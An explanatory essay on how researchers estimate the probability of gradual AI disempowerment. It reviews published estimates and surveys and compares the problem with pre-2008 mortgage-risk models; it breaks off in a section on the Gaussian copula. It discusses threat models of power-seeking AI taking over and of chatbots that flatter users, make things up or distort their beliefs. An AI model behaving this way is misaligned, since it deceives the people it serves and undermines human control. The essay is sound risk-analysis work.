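# What finance, climate science and ecology teach about estimating the risk of gradual AI disempowerment

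## What gradual AI disempowerment is and why its probability is hard to estimate

Gradual AI disempowerment is the possibility that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI systems take over the work and decisions that now give people that influence. This could happen without any AI, company or government intending it. The idea is fairly new in research on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Researchers used to picture an AI catastrophe mainly as a sudden event, in which a system far more capable than its makers escapes their control and acts against them.

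In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, in which catastrophe is sudden, from "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative version, harms that are not existential on their own, such as a flood of AI-made misinformation or a series of economic disruptions, weaken a society's ability to recover until a further shock causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually trivial but add up to a significant total. Gradual disempowerment is closely related to accumulative risk, but it can happen without a collapse.

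### Losing influence without a takeover

The fullest statement of the argument is *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025. *Position*, a shorter, peer-reviewed version by the same group (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues), followed six months later. The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well, but nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems in line partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on them. This implicit control is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and it needs enough of them to consent to its rule. A company needs workers. Ideas and customs survive only if people pass them on. Rulers and managers who neglect the people they depend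 on tend to get worse results, so they have a reason to treat those people decently even where nobody can vote them out.

AI that does the same work more cheaply removes that reason a little at a time. Each replacement can be sensible on its own. A firm that keeps people in jobs that software does better will lose business to one that does not, and a ministry that processes claims by machine will probably process them faster. Oil states offer a partial precedent. A government that lives on oil revenue (political scientists call it a rentier state) can manage with less from its taxpayers, and it often gives them less say in return. But even an oil state needs soldiers and officials, and AI could replace those too.

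Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may worsen existing faults. Where a market rewards something bad for people, such as media that keep them scrolling, more capable software will help companies profit from it more efficiently.

Pressure then spreads from one system to another. If income moves from wages to the owners of AI, the money available for lobbying moves with it, and the resulting laws may speed up the shift. If AI also produces most of what people read and watch, it changes the public debate in which they might object. These links also complicate remedies. A state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, and people might live well on it, but they would then depend on the state for everything just when it needed them least. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats this as shifting a burden from one system to another, which helps only if the second system stays responsive to people.

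In this account, disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. It does not require a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, or a scheming one, which hides such goals. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. It models a pathway in which capable AI is widely adopted, people lose their jobs, and they then cannot afford to survive. In that model, most of the risk management has to happen downstream, in how society absorbs AI and provides for people. Even thorough testing of each AI system before release would not catch the problem.

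How bad disempowerment would be depends on whether it is relative or absolute. In the relative case, people's share of influence shrinks, though their lives may keep improving. For example, they might grow richer while owning and directing a shrinking part of the economy, and receive excellent services from a state that takes little notice of what they think. In the absolute case, people can no longer secure what they need, because they cannot outbid AI-run businesses for land and energy or because the state stops protecting them. In culture, relative disempowerment might mean that people become a minor audience for a culture that machines mostly make for one another, while absolute disempowerment might mean living among ideas that actively harm them. A forecaster who counts relative disempowerment will arrive at a much higher probability than one who counts only the absolute kind, and the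 two may not notice that they are forecasting different things.

### Multiplying premises

The usual way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to break the scenario into steps, give each step a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) did this for the takeover scenario in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

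| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would gain it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
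| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. A year later Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10%.

The arithmetic rests on a rule that holds whether or not the events are independent. The probability that A, B and C all happen equals the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, times the probability of C given both. The conditional probabilities capture any dependence between the events, and a person has to estimate them. Carlsmith lists several ways in which that person may go wrong. It is hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true, so people tend to treat the steps as less connected than they are. People also dislike giving any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the estimate. The conclusion can also be true when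 a premise is false, which makes the product a lower bound on the conclusion's probability.

The result ranged from about 1% with low guesses for the premises to about 40% with high ones. Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%. This agreement is only weak support for the estimate, because Carlsmith had tried to keep the two sets of numbers consistent.

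Despite its faults, the method suits the takeover scenario fairly well. The steps come in a natural order, since nobody can deploy a system before someone has built it. The estimate also specifies a date and, for one step, a dollar figure. But it deliberately excludes every scenario that does not centre on AI seeking power, so gradual disempowerment needs a separate estimate.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) splits the total risk into outcomes that pass through a civilisation-wide catastrophe and outcomes that do not. Gradual disempowerment falls in the second part, and an analyst who leaves that part out in effect sets its probability to zero.

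### Where the chain breaks

Gradual disempowerment is hard to divide into a sequence of premises, such as the economy ceasing to depend on people, then the state, then culture. The order is arbitrary, and the three changes would probably overlap for decades. Each would happen by degrees rather than on a particular date, so a premise like "the state no longer needs taxpayers" can be partly true. The probability that the state follows the economy therefore depends on how far the economy has changed and how long ago it did so, which a single percentage can't show.

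Feedback makes the probability even harder to estimate. A feedback is a loop in which a change in one part of a system eventually affects that same part again. Reinforcing feedback enlarges the original change, as when AI companies use their profits to win laws that raise their profits. In such a loop, no premise comes first. A modeller can get round this by dividing time into years and letting each system's state this year depend on all the systems' states last year. This is mathematically sound but requires a lot of information. Three systems that are each either working or failing have eight joint states, so the modeller needs a probability for each of the 64 possible transitions from one year to the next. Historical data exist for hardly any of them.

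Feedback can also be stabilising, meaning that it works against a change. For example, layoffs could cause a public backlash that leads to limits on AI. Carlsmith expected similar feedback after serious AI accidents, such as product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and noted that nuclear accidents had reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include only reinforcing feedback.

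It is also unclear how much human agency must be lost to count as disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1 but say the scale is uncalibrated and has no threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes thresholds among its open questions, along with the lack of a reference point, since no society has ever had institutions that could do without people. Kasirzadeh discusses how to set a critical threshold but does not set one.

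The requirement of permanence also makes the probability hard to estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki count the loss of influence as existential only if no realistic way back remains, and failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that. A forecast of permanent disempowerment by 2070 could therefore still be unsettled in 2071, whereas a forecast of a hurricane season's damage can be checked after the season ends.

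### Three systems, each with a 20% chance of failing

The chance that several systems fail together depends on how closely they are linked. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of slipping out of human influence by some date. If the three failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they are fully dependent, so that either all three happen or none does, the chance is 20%, which is 25 times higher even though the estimate for each system is the same.

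Real cases would lie somewhere between, and one possible reason is a common cause, a single outside pressure that pushes several systems towards failure at once. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that AI takes over most office work within a few years. If it does, each system has a 65% chance of failing; if it does not, each has a 5% chance. The overall chance for each system is still 20% (a quarter of 65% plus three quarters of 5%). Although the systems do not affect one another in this example, the chance that all three fail is about 6.9%, more than eight times what it would be if their failures were independent.

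| How the failures are related | All three fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one failure saves the other two systems | 0% | 60% |
| Independent | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Common cause, as above | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Fully dependent | 20% | 20% |

The top row is an extreme form of stabilising feedback, in which people lose one system, take fright and hold on to the rest. Independence is therefore neither the most cautious nor the most optimistic assumption, though it is the most convenient. Stronger links between the systems make it more likely that people lose all three, but less likely that they lose any at all. Dependence therefore raises the risk if people count as disempowered only once they have lost all three, but the joint probability is the wrong figure to calculate if losing the state alone is enough to make the loss permanent. Until the definition of disempowerment includes an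 end point, it is unclear which probability to calculate.

Contagion, the passing of failure from one part to another, also changes each part's own chance of failing. Suppose the economy has a 20% chance of failing, and the state has a 20% chance of failing if the economy is sound and a 50% chance if it has failed. The state's overall chance is then 26%. A forecaster who says "20% for the state" has to make clear whether that includes the effect of economic failure. Otherwise, a later calculation may count that effect twice or leave it out. Modellers call the size of such an effect the coupling strength.

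In several fields, systemic risk means the risk that a whole system fails through the links between its parts, and not only through the failure of one part. Some of these systems have tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which a system moves to a different state and does not return when the pressure eases slightly. For example, a clear lake that turns murky from fertiliser run-off may stay murky even after farmers cut the run-off to the level at which the lake was last clear. A cascade occurs when one failure or tipping sets off others in turn. The claim that gradual disempowerment would be irreversible is in effect a claim that societies have such tipping points. This is plausible in places, for instance where nobody remains who knows how to do the work that AI took over, but it needs evidence separate from the evidence that AI is spreading.

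Any number in the table could be wrong, such as a 20% that should be 10%. Analysts handle this uncertainty by trying many values and reporting the range of results. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which equations or channels belong in the model, and Jedlička's objection is an example. If backlash is a real force and the model omits it, ten thousand runs with different percentages will still give a range around the wrong answer. Carlsmith had a mild form of this problem when sampling the premises from ranges of probabilities. The spread of results narrowed somewhat, but the procedure missed some of the correlations between premises.

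### What to ask of an estimate

Other fields faced these difficulties first. Before 2008, financial analysts had to judge how many American mortgages would default together, and economists have since tried to measure how losses spread between banks. Climate scientists simulate how a melting ice sheet might disturb an ocean current, while economists estimate the cost of each degree of warming. Fisheries scientists estimated how many cod remained off Newfoundland. Other ecologists calculate the odds that a species will die out, or look for signs that an ecosystem is about to shift. All of them produced numerical estimates, some of which are now old enough to compare with what happened.

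When reading any of these estimates, it helps to know what it measures. Often it measures a proxy for the quantity of interest, or it is a conditional estimate, which gives the probability or the loss if some scenario occurs but not how likely the scenario is. The source of the links between the parts is just as important. These links may be observed, obtained from experts, or assumed because the calculation requires them, and the three-system example shows how much the result can depend on which source is used.

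A third question is how anyone checked the number. The best check is usually a backtest, in which researchers run a method on past events that they did not use to build it. There have been enough bank failures for this to work, but it is hard to see which past events would serve for the disempowerment of a whole society. The last question is whether the method errs in a known direction. If it does, a reader can still treat its output as a floor or a ceiling, which isn't possible when a method has missed on both sides.

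## The numbers published so far on AI disempowerment

So far, people have estimated the probability of AI disempowerment mainly by asking experts or using their own judgment. The estimates range from about 2% to 85%, but they refer to different events by different dates, and some of the people who gave them were already far more worried about AI than others.

### Two personal estimates

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. In an interview recorded in August 2025, Rob Wiblin asked him for separate probabilities for a sudden and a gradual loss of control, but Duvenaud gave this single figure. By doom, he meant a world in which almost everything he values is gone. That could include a world where people survive as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs.

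It is hard to say how much of the 70–80% comes from gradual disempowerment. In the future Duvenaud considers most likely, gradual disempowerment is already some way along when alignment fails or a faster takeover happens. A forecaster could reasonably count that outcome as gradual disempowerment or as something else.

The 70–80% estimate also depends heavily on an ethical view about which futures count as bad. Wiblin asked how it would change if a future full of competing non-human intelligences counted as good. Duvenaud answered 5 or 10%, for the risk that one stable power takes over and locks in mostly wrong values. The estimate fell about tenfold because fewer futures counted as doom, not because Duvenaud had changed any prediction about what would happen.

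In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, AI researcher Critch (2024) gives separate probabilities for two routes to human extinction. Critch puts a 35% chance on humanity losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligences (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) and dying out as a result. An "additional 50%" covers a slower process, in which people hand over one industry after another until the automated industries can sustain an economy without them, and pollution, exhausted resources or war then kill everyone. Critch expects most of the handover between 2030 and 2040 and the last deaths by 2050.

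The two events exclude each other, so Critch adds their probabilities and gets an 85% chance of extinction. The 50% for gradual extinction therefore already accounts for the 35% chance of an early takeover. If no early takeover happens, the chance of gradual extinction is 50/65, or about 77%. A reader who accepts that 77% but thinks an early takeover is only 10% likely would estimate a 69% chance of gradual extinction (90% of 77%), which is higher than Critch's 50%.

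One commenter objected that technology advanced enough to run the whole economy would probably cause a sudden loss of control first. Critch agreed that this applied to any extinction completed within ten years, but placed the gradual risk later. His 50% estimate covers only extinction. Critch thinks people without economic or political power would not survive for long, but someone who expects them to live on comfortably can't use the 50% as a probability of disempowerment.

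### Who answers the surveys

In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no end date. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A mean this far above the median usually indicates that a minority gave very high figures.

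*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began. Some of the difference between the surveys may come from the wording, which added "unimpeded", and from the more than two years of AI progress between them. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are also more likely to be worried about it.

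The same problem affects a February 2026 survey of attendees of a summit for leaders in the existential-risk field. The organisers asked them to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

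The organisers warned that most respondents had already decided these risks deserved their attention. One critic complained that the guest list favoured a single cluster of like-minded people, who were then given memos written by some of its most prominent members. The critic thought this cluster represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Because of how respondents were selected, the 25% figure can't represent the views of AI experts in general. It could still be accurate, since people may have entered the field because they had looked hard at the evidence.

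Respondents also disagreed about what they were forecasting, so the median of 25% combines answers to at least two different questions. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if no present-day humans were around. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and not necessarily a bad one.

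### Catastrophes that are easier to count

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked a much more precise question. LEAP regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

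If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, the median expert puts this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Each estimate assumes one of these scenarios, so neither the 2% nor the 10% is the panel's overall forecast.

A peaceful loss of influence would not count towards either figure, however complete it was, so the 10% should not be read as a low estimate of disempowerment. The choice of threshold also makes a large difference. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

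LEAP's question on democracy is closer to the political side of disempowerment. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, currently classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the other eight will also be classed as authoritarian by 2040. However, an authoritarian government can be run entirely by people, so ordinary citizens could lose their say without the rulers losing theirs to AI.

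*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, each estimating severity only for risks in their own area. Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the mean estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 18.0% for the concentration of power and 16.6% for competitive races to deploy AI. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimates fell to 11% and 7%.

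These five-year probabilities are far higher than LEAP's, mostly because the threshold for a catastrophe is lower. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which a single severe hurricane can cause), global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule. An expert who answered 18% could have had any of these in mind, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Their category also covers a few people gaining concentrated power, which differs from humanity as a whole losing power.

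### The share of the gradual route

An older study, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), comes closest to isolating a gradual route. In August 2020, the researchers asked 135 people working in AI safety and governance research to suppose that an AI-related existential catastrophe had happened. The 75 who replied divided 100% probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. One scenario came from *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano. In it, AI becomes very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, and goals that are harder to measure lose out, which leads to a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

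In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, the median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite the similar medians: 77% gave at least one scenario 5% or less, while every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

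Respondents gave these percentages assuming that a catastrophe had happened. Multiplying a percentage by the chance of catastrophe gives the scenario's overall probability. If the slow scenario's share is 12%, the summit's 25% chance of catastrophe gives it a probability of 3%, and the AI researchers' 5% gives 0.6%. These estimates are rough, because they multiply medians from different people in different years, but both are far below Critch's 50%. The survey predates *Gradual Disempowerment* by more than four years, and respondents in 2020 may have put some of what that paper describes under "other".

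| Who estimated | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duvenaud, to Wiblin | Loss of almost everything Duvenaud values | 2100 | 70–80% |
| Critch | Extinction after a gradual handover to AI | 2050 | 50% |
| 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
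| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Experts polled by Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from concentrated power, no new countermeasures | 2030 | Mean 18% |
| Researchers polled by Clarke and colleagues | Slow scenario, given an AI catastrophe | No date | Median 10–12.5% |

Some who have studied gradual disempowerment closely decline to estimate its probability. The careers charity 80,000 Hours says in its profile *Gradual Disempowerment* that it is "very uncertain" how likely the various scenarios are. It finds them hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI and from questions about the moral status of digital minds.

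### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Researchers have also begun to measure how AI affects people now. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each of these. For example, a chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a government plot, or that makes things up, has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

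One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorting value judgments or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 0.01%. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% on software development.

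The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this counts as agreement even when the model rates a case "severe" and the human rates it "moderate". Severe cases are so rare that a few such errors could noticeably change their rate.

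Two other findings fit the worry about gradual disempowerment better than the low rates do. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot, its users or the mix of people leaving feedback had changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its chatbot to please people in the short run could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

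None of this measures people's influence over the economy or the state. Under this definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if they understand their situation and act on their values. A population that had lost all its influence could still score well if it understood what had happened. The researchers suggest how empowerment in this sense might be linked to influence. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams defer to AI on questions of value, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody holds.

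### Forecasts of work and pay

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) reports forecasts for the American economy from five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected considerable AI progress by 2030 but only a small fall in labour force participation, about what an ageing population would cause anyway.

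Their rapid scenario is close to LEAP's, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the experts expect labor force participation to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attribute about half of that drop, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists also forecast 55%, a level last seen before women entered paid work in large numbers, and expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth.

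If these forecasts are right, the American economy will still depend on a great many workers in 2050. Duvenaud would not find this very reassuring, because he complained in the interview with Wiblin that most economists assume machines will go on complementing human labour and do not seriously consider machines that compete with people at everything. Karger and colleagues found that the forecasters disagreed mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. They also disagreed more within groups than between them. This looks like structural uncertainty, which better forecasts of AI progress would not remove.

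Participation is also an imperfect guide to economic influence. It includes people who are looking for work but can't find any, and it doesn't measure what workers earn. Labour's share of national income, which measures pay directly, could fall a long way while most adults stayed in the workforce. In one model that Karger and colleagues review, productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains.

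### Measures that could track human influence

The labour share is among the measures that *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes for tracking disempowerment. For some of them, good data already exist.

| Proposed measure | Data |
|---|---|
| **Economy** | |
| Labour's share of GDP | Yes: about 60% in the United States for over a century |
| AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | Would need a new category in national accounts |
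| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes; AI spending without supervision | Companies would have to report them |
| Wealth in AI-heavy compared with human-centred industries | Partial: company accounts exist, but the categories need defining |
| **Culture** | |
| Share of popular content that people, rather than AI, create | Would need a reliable way to tell them apart |
| How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Partial: Sharma and colleagues rate users' attachment to one chatbot |
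| AI's ability to persuade, move people emotionally or create ideologies | Researchers can test models directly |
| **Politics** | |
| Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can follow it | Researchers can calculate it from published laws |
| AI's role in courts, policy-making and security forces | Depends on what governments disclose |
| How far democratic processes still affect outcomes | Partial: democracy indices rate institutions |

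The best data are on the economy. The labour share measures how much the economy relies on people to make things, and consumer spending, at around 70% of American GDP, measures how much it relies on them to buy things. A falling labour share would not necessarily mean that ordinary people were losing influence, since they could earn less from work but own the machines. The share could also hold steady while AI took over the decisions that matter. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them.

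They also suggest tracking how power in one system becomes power in another, for example through AI's involvement in lobbying. This would help a modeller estimate how strongly the systems are coupled, which measures of single systems cannot show.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that a co-author who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud's own project would allow a kind of backtest. The plan is to train a language model only on text written before 1930, have it estimate how likely various headlines from 1940 are, and improve the method until the forecasts are good. A model trained on text up to 2025 could then use the same method to forecast 2035. The backtest would show whether the method works for ordinary historical change, but it couldn't test forecasts of a society that could do without people, because the 1940 headlines contain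 no example of one.

### Low influence now and permanent loss

If all of these measures existed and were falling, people would have less influence than before, but they would not necessarily be likely to lose it for good. Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) describe three steps, in which people first transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful agency, and then lose every realistic means of getting it back. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, a government that lets AI run its tax system has delegated a great deal, but it has not permanently lost control if it can still replace the system and has officials who know how to do the work.

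Two countries whose citizens have equally little influence today can differ widely in how likely those citizens are to regain it. If they have a 5% chance each year of winning it back, the chance that they are still without it after 50 years is about 8% (0.95^50). If the yearly chance is 1%, that figure is about 61%. Every measure in the table could give the same reading for both countries at the start.

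If the annual chance of people recovering their lost influence stayed at 1%, they would almost certainly recover it eventually, though it might take centuries. For the loss to be permanent, that chance has to keep shrinking towards zero. An index of disempowerment would therefore need to include things like whether people keep the skills, legal powers and spare capacity to take work back from AI. Most of the proposed measures leave these out.

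Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI can do and society's capacity to control it, which widens whenever AI's capabilities grow faster than that capacity. They point out that the gap may widen and still leave an adequate safety margin, or stop growing when it is already dangerous. They offer no agreed scale for either quantity and give no probability of disempowerment.

### Would people fight back?

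The chance of winning influence back depends partly on how hard people try. Jedlička argued in August 2026 that the gradual scenarios are weakest on this point, because they contain only reinforcing feedback and so describe people who do not resist as their society moves towards catastrophe. People have resisted disruptive technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers recently went on strike for limits on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

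Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. Europe has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's ruling party tightly controls how companies use the technology. AI would therefore spread at different speeds, and some societies might avoid the worst of the disempowerment.

Forecasts can provoke resistance. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. A forecast of disempowerment could instead help prevent what it predicts, if it frightened enough voters into demanding limits on AI. A figure like 70–80% would then be hard to judge, because belief in the forecast might have helped people escape disempowerment.

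The objection implies a wider range of possible futures, but not necessarily safer ones. Jedlička expects serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who lose out to it, possibly before AI becomes very advanced. That conflict would make a smooth decline less likely and a violent upheaval more likely.

Defenders of the gradual scenarios can fairly point out that *Gradual Disempowerment* considers resistance, including regulation, taxes on AI and cultural opposition. It expects these to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading a restriction when it costs them more profit. The paper also argues that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say. Uneven adoption would therefore help only if the cautious countries could withstand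 pressure from the rest.

Resistance could speed up the loss of influence. Duvenaud told Wiblin that states can tolerate protest today partly because most people have jobs to go to. If a third of the population had nothing to do but agitate, with AI to help them, governments might feel they had to restrict civil liberties. Backlash would then be a reinforcing feedback, and a modeller who treated it as stabilising would give it the wrong sign.

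Neither side has measured how strong these responses would be. The median expert and the median superforecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block or restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But a government could do that and still replace its clerks with AI. The historical examples are also an imperfect guide to the future. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and the striking writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts. A strike costs an employer less as AI gets better at the work, so resistance would probably have to come early to succeed.

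## Mortgage-loss models before the 2008 crisis

American house prices peaked in mid-2006 and then fell nationwide. Homeowners defaulted on far more mortgages than lenders had planned for, and the losses set off the largest financial crisis in decades. Banks, credit-rating agencies and a federal regulator had estimated how many mortgages might default at the same time. Unlike forecasts of AI disempowerment, these estimates could soon be checked against what happened, and some parts proved much more accurate than others.

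### Value at risk and calm data

Large banks commonly summarised their trading risk as value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should only rarely exceed over a set period. A bank whose one-day value at risk is $10 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100. The figure doesn't show how much more, so two banks can both report $10 million even if one loses $11 million on those days and the other loses $1 billion.

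The simplest way to calculate value at risk is to work out what the bank's current portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days and pick roughly the fifth-worst result. The estimate can never be worse than the worst of those 500 days. Another version measures the typical size of daily price swings and assumes that they follow a bell curve. If a $1 billion portfolio's daily swings had a standard deviation of 0.5% over a few calm years, its value at risk would be about $12 million. In a turbulent year with a standard deviation of 2%, it would be about $47 million. A bank that relies on data from the calm years will keep reporting the lower figure until after the turbulence has begun.

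Mortgage analysts had the same problem on a longer timescale. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009) found essentially no subprime loans (mortgages for people with poor credit records) before 1998, and house prices then rose until 2006. If a national fall in prices begins once every 30 years on average, a seven-year record has about a 79% chance of containing none. Analysts at one large bank knew about this gap. In June 2005 they wrote that they would not project losses for price falls steeper than 2.5%, because their data contained no meaningful falls. Six months later, analysts at the same bank called a national decline "remote" because prices had not fallen over a full year since at least 1972. A rival bank's analysts pointed out that this was true only before adjusting for inflation.

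A longer record would not necessarily have helped. Gerardi and colleagues fitted a default model to property records from Massachusetts, where prices had slumped in the early 1990s, and then gave it the price falls that followed. When fitted to records from 1990 to 2004, the model accounted for only a third of the foreclosures among subprime borrowers who had bought homes in 2005. When fitted only to records from 2000 to 2004, when prices only rose, it accounted for more than 60%. The longer record included a slump but hardly any subprime buyers who had lived through it, so the model underestimated how risky subprime buyers were.

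### Cutting a pool of loans into tranches

Investment banks bought thousands of subprime mortgages, pooled them and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. They divided these claims into tranches, layers that absorb losses in a fixed order. The junior tranche loses money first and pays the highest return, while the senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it have been wiped out.

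Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate this with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pay $1. A bank pools them and sells two $1 tranches. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing and the junior tranche a 19% chance. With three bonds and three tranches, the chances are 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1%, so two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than any of the original bonds.

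The bank can then repeat the process with the junior tranches that nobody wants. If it pools two junior tranches from separate pairs of bonds, where each tranche has a 19% chance of failing, and divides that pool, the new senior tranche has only a 3.6% chance of failing. Securities made by dividing a pool of debts are called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, and a CDO made from the tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

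These figures assume that the bonds default independently. If the two bonds always default together, the senior tranche has the same 10% chance of failing as each bond. Dependence similarly changed the odds for the three systems in the opening section. Rating agencies had little experience of estimating dependence because, for most of a century, they had graded one company's debt at a time, which didn't require them to consider whether other companies would fail in the same year.

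They had good commercial reasons to learn. Roughly 60% of structured securities worldwide were rated AAA, the top grade, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. By 2006, Moody's, one of the three main rating agencies, was earning 44% of its revenue from rating structured securities.

### The Gaussian copula

The agencies did this with a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. Li (1999), in *On Default Correlation*, proposed using it for debts. An analyst would first estimate how long each borrower was likely to last before defaulting, then choose a copula to describe how these times were related. This was convenient because it separated each borrower's own risk, for which data existed, from the dependence between borrowers. Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's all used versions of the method in their rating software, as Coval and colleagues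 note.

The simplest version has one common factor and uses normal distributions, or bell curves, throughout. Each borrower has a score:

X = √ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·Z

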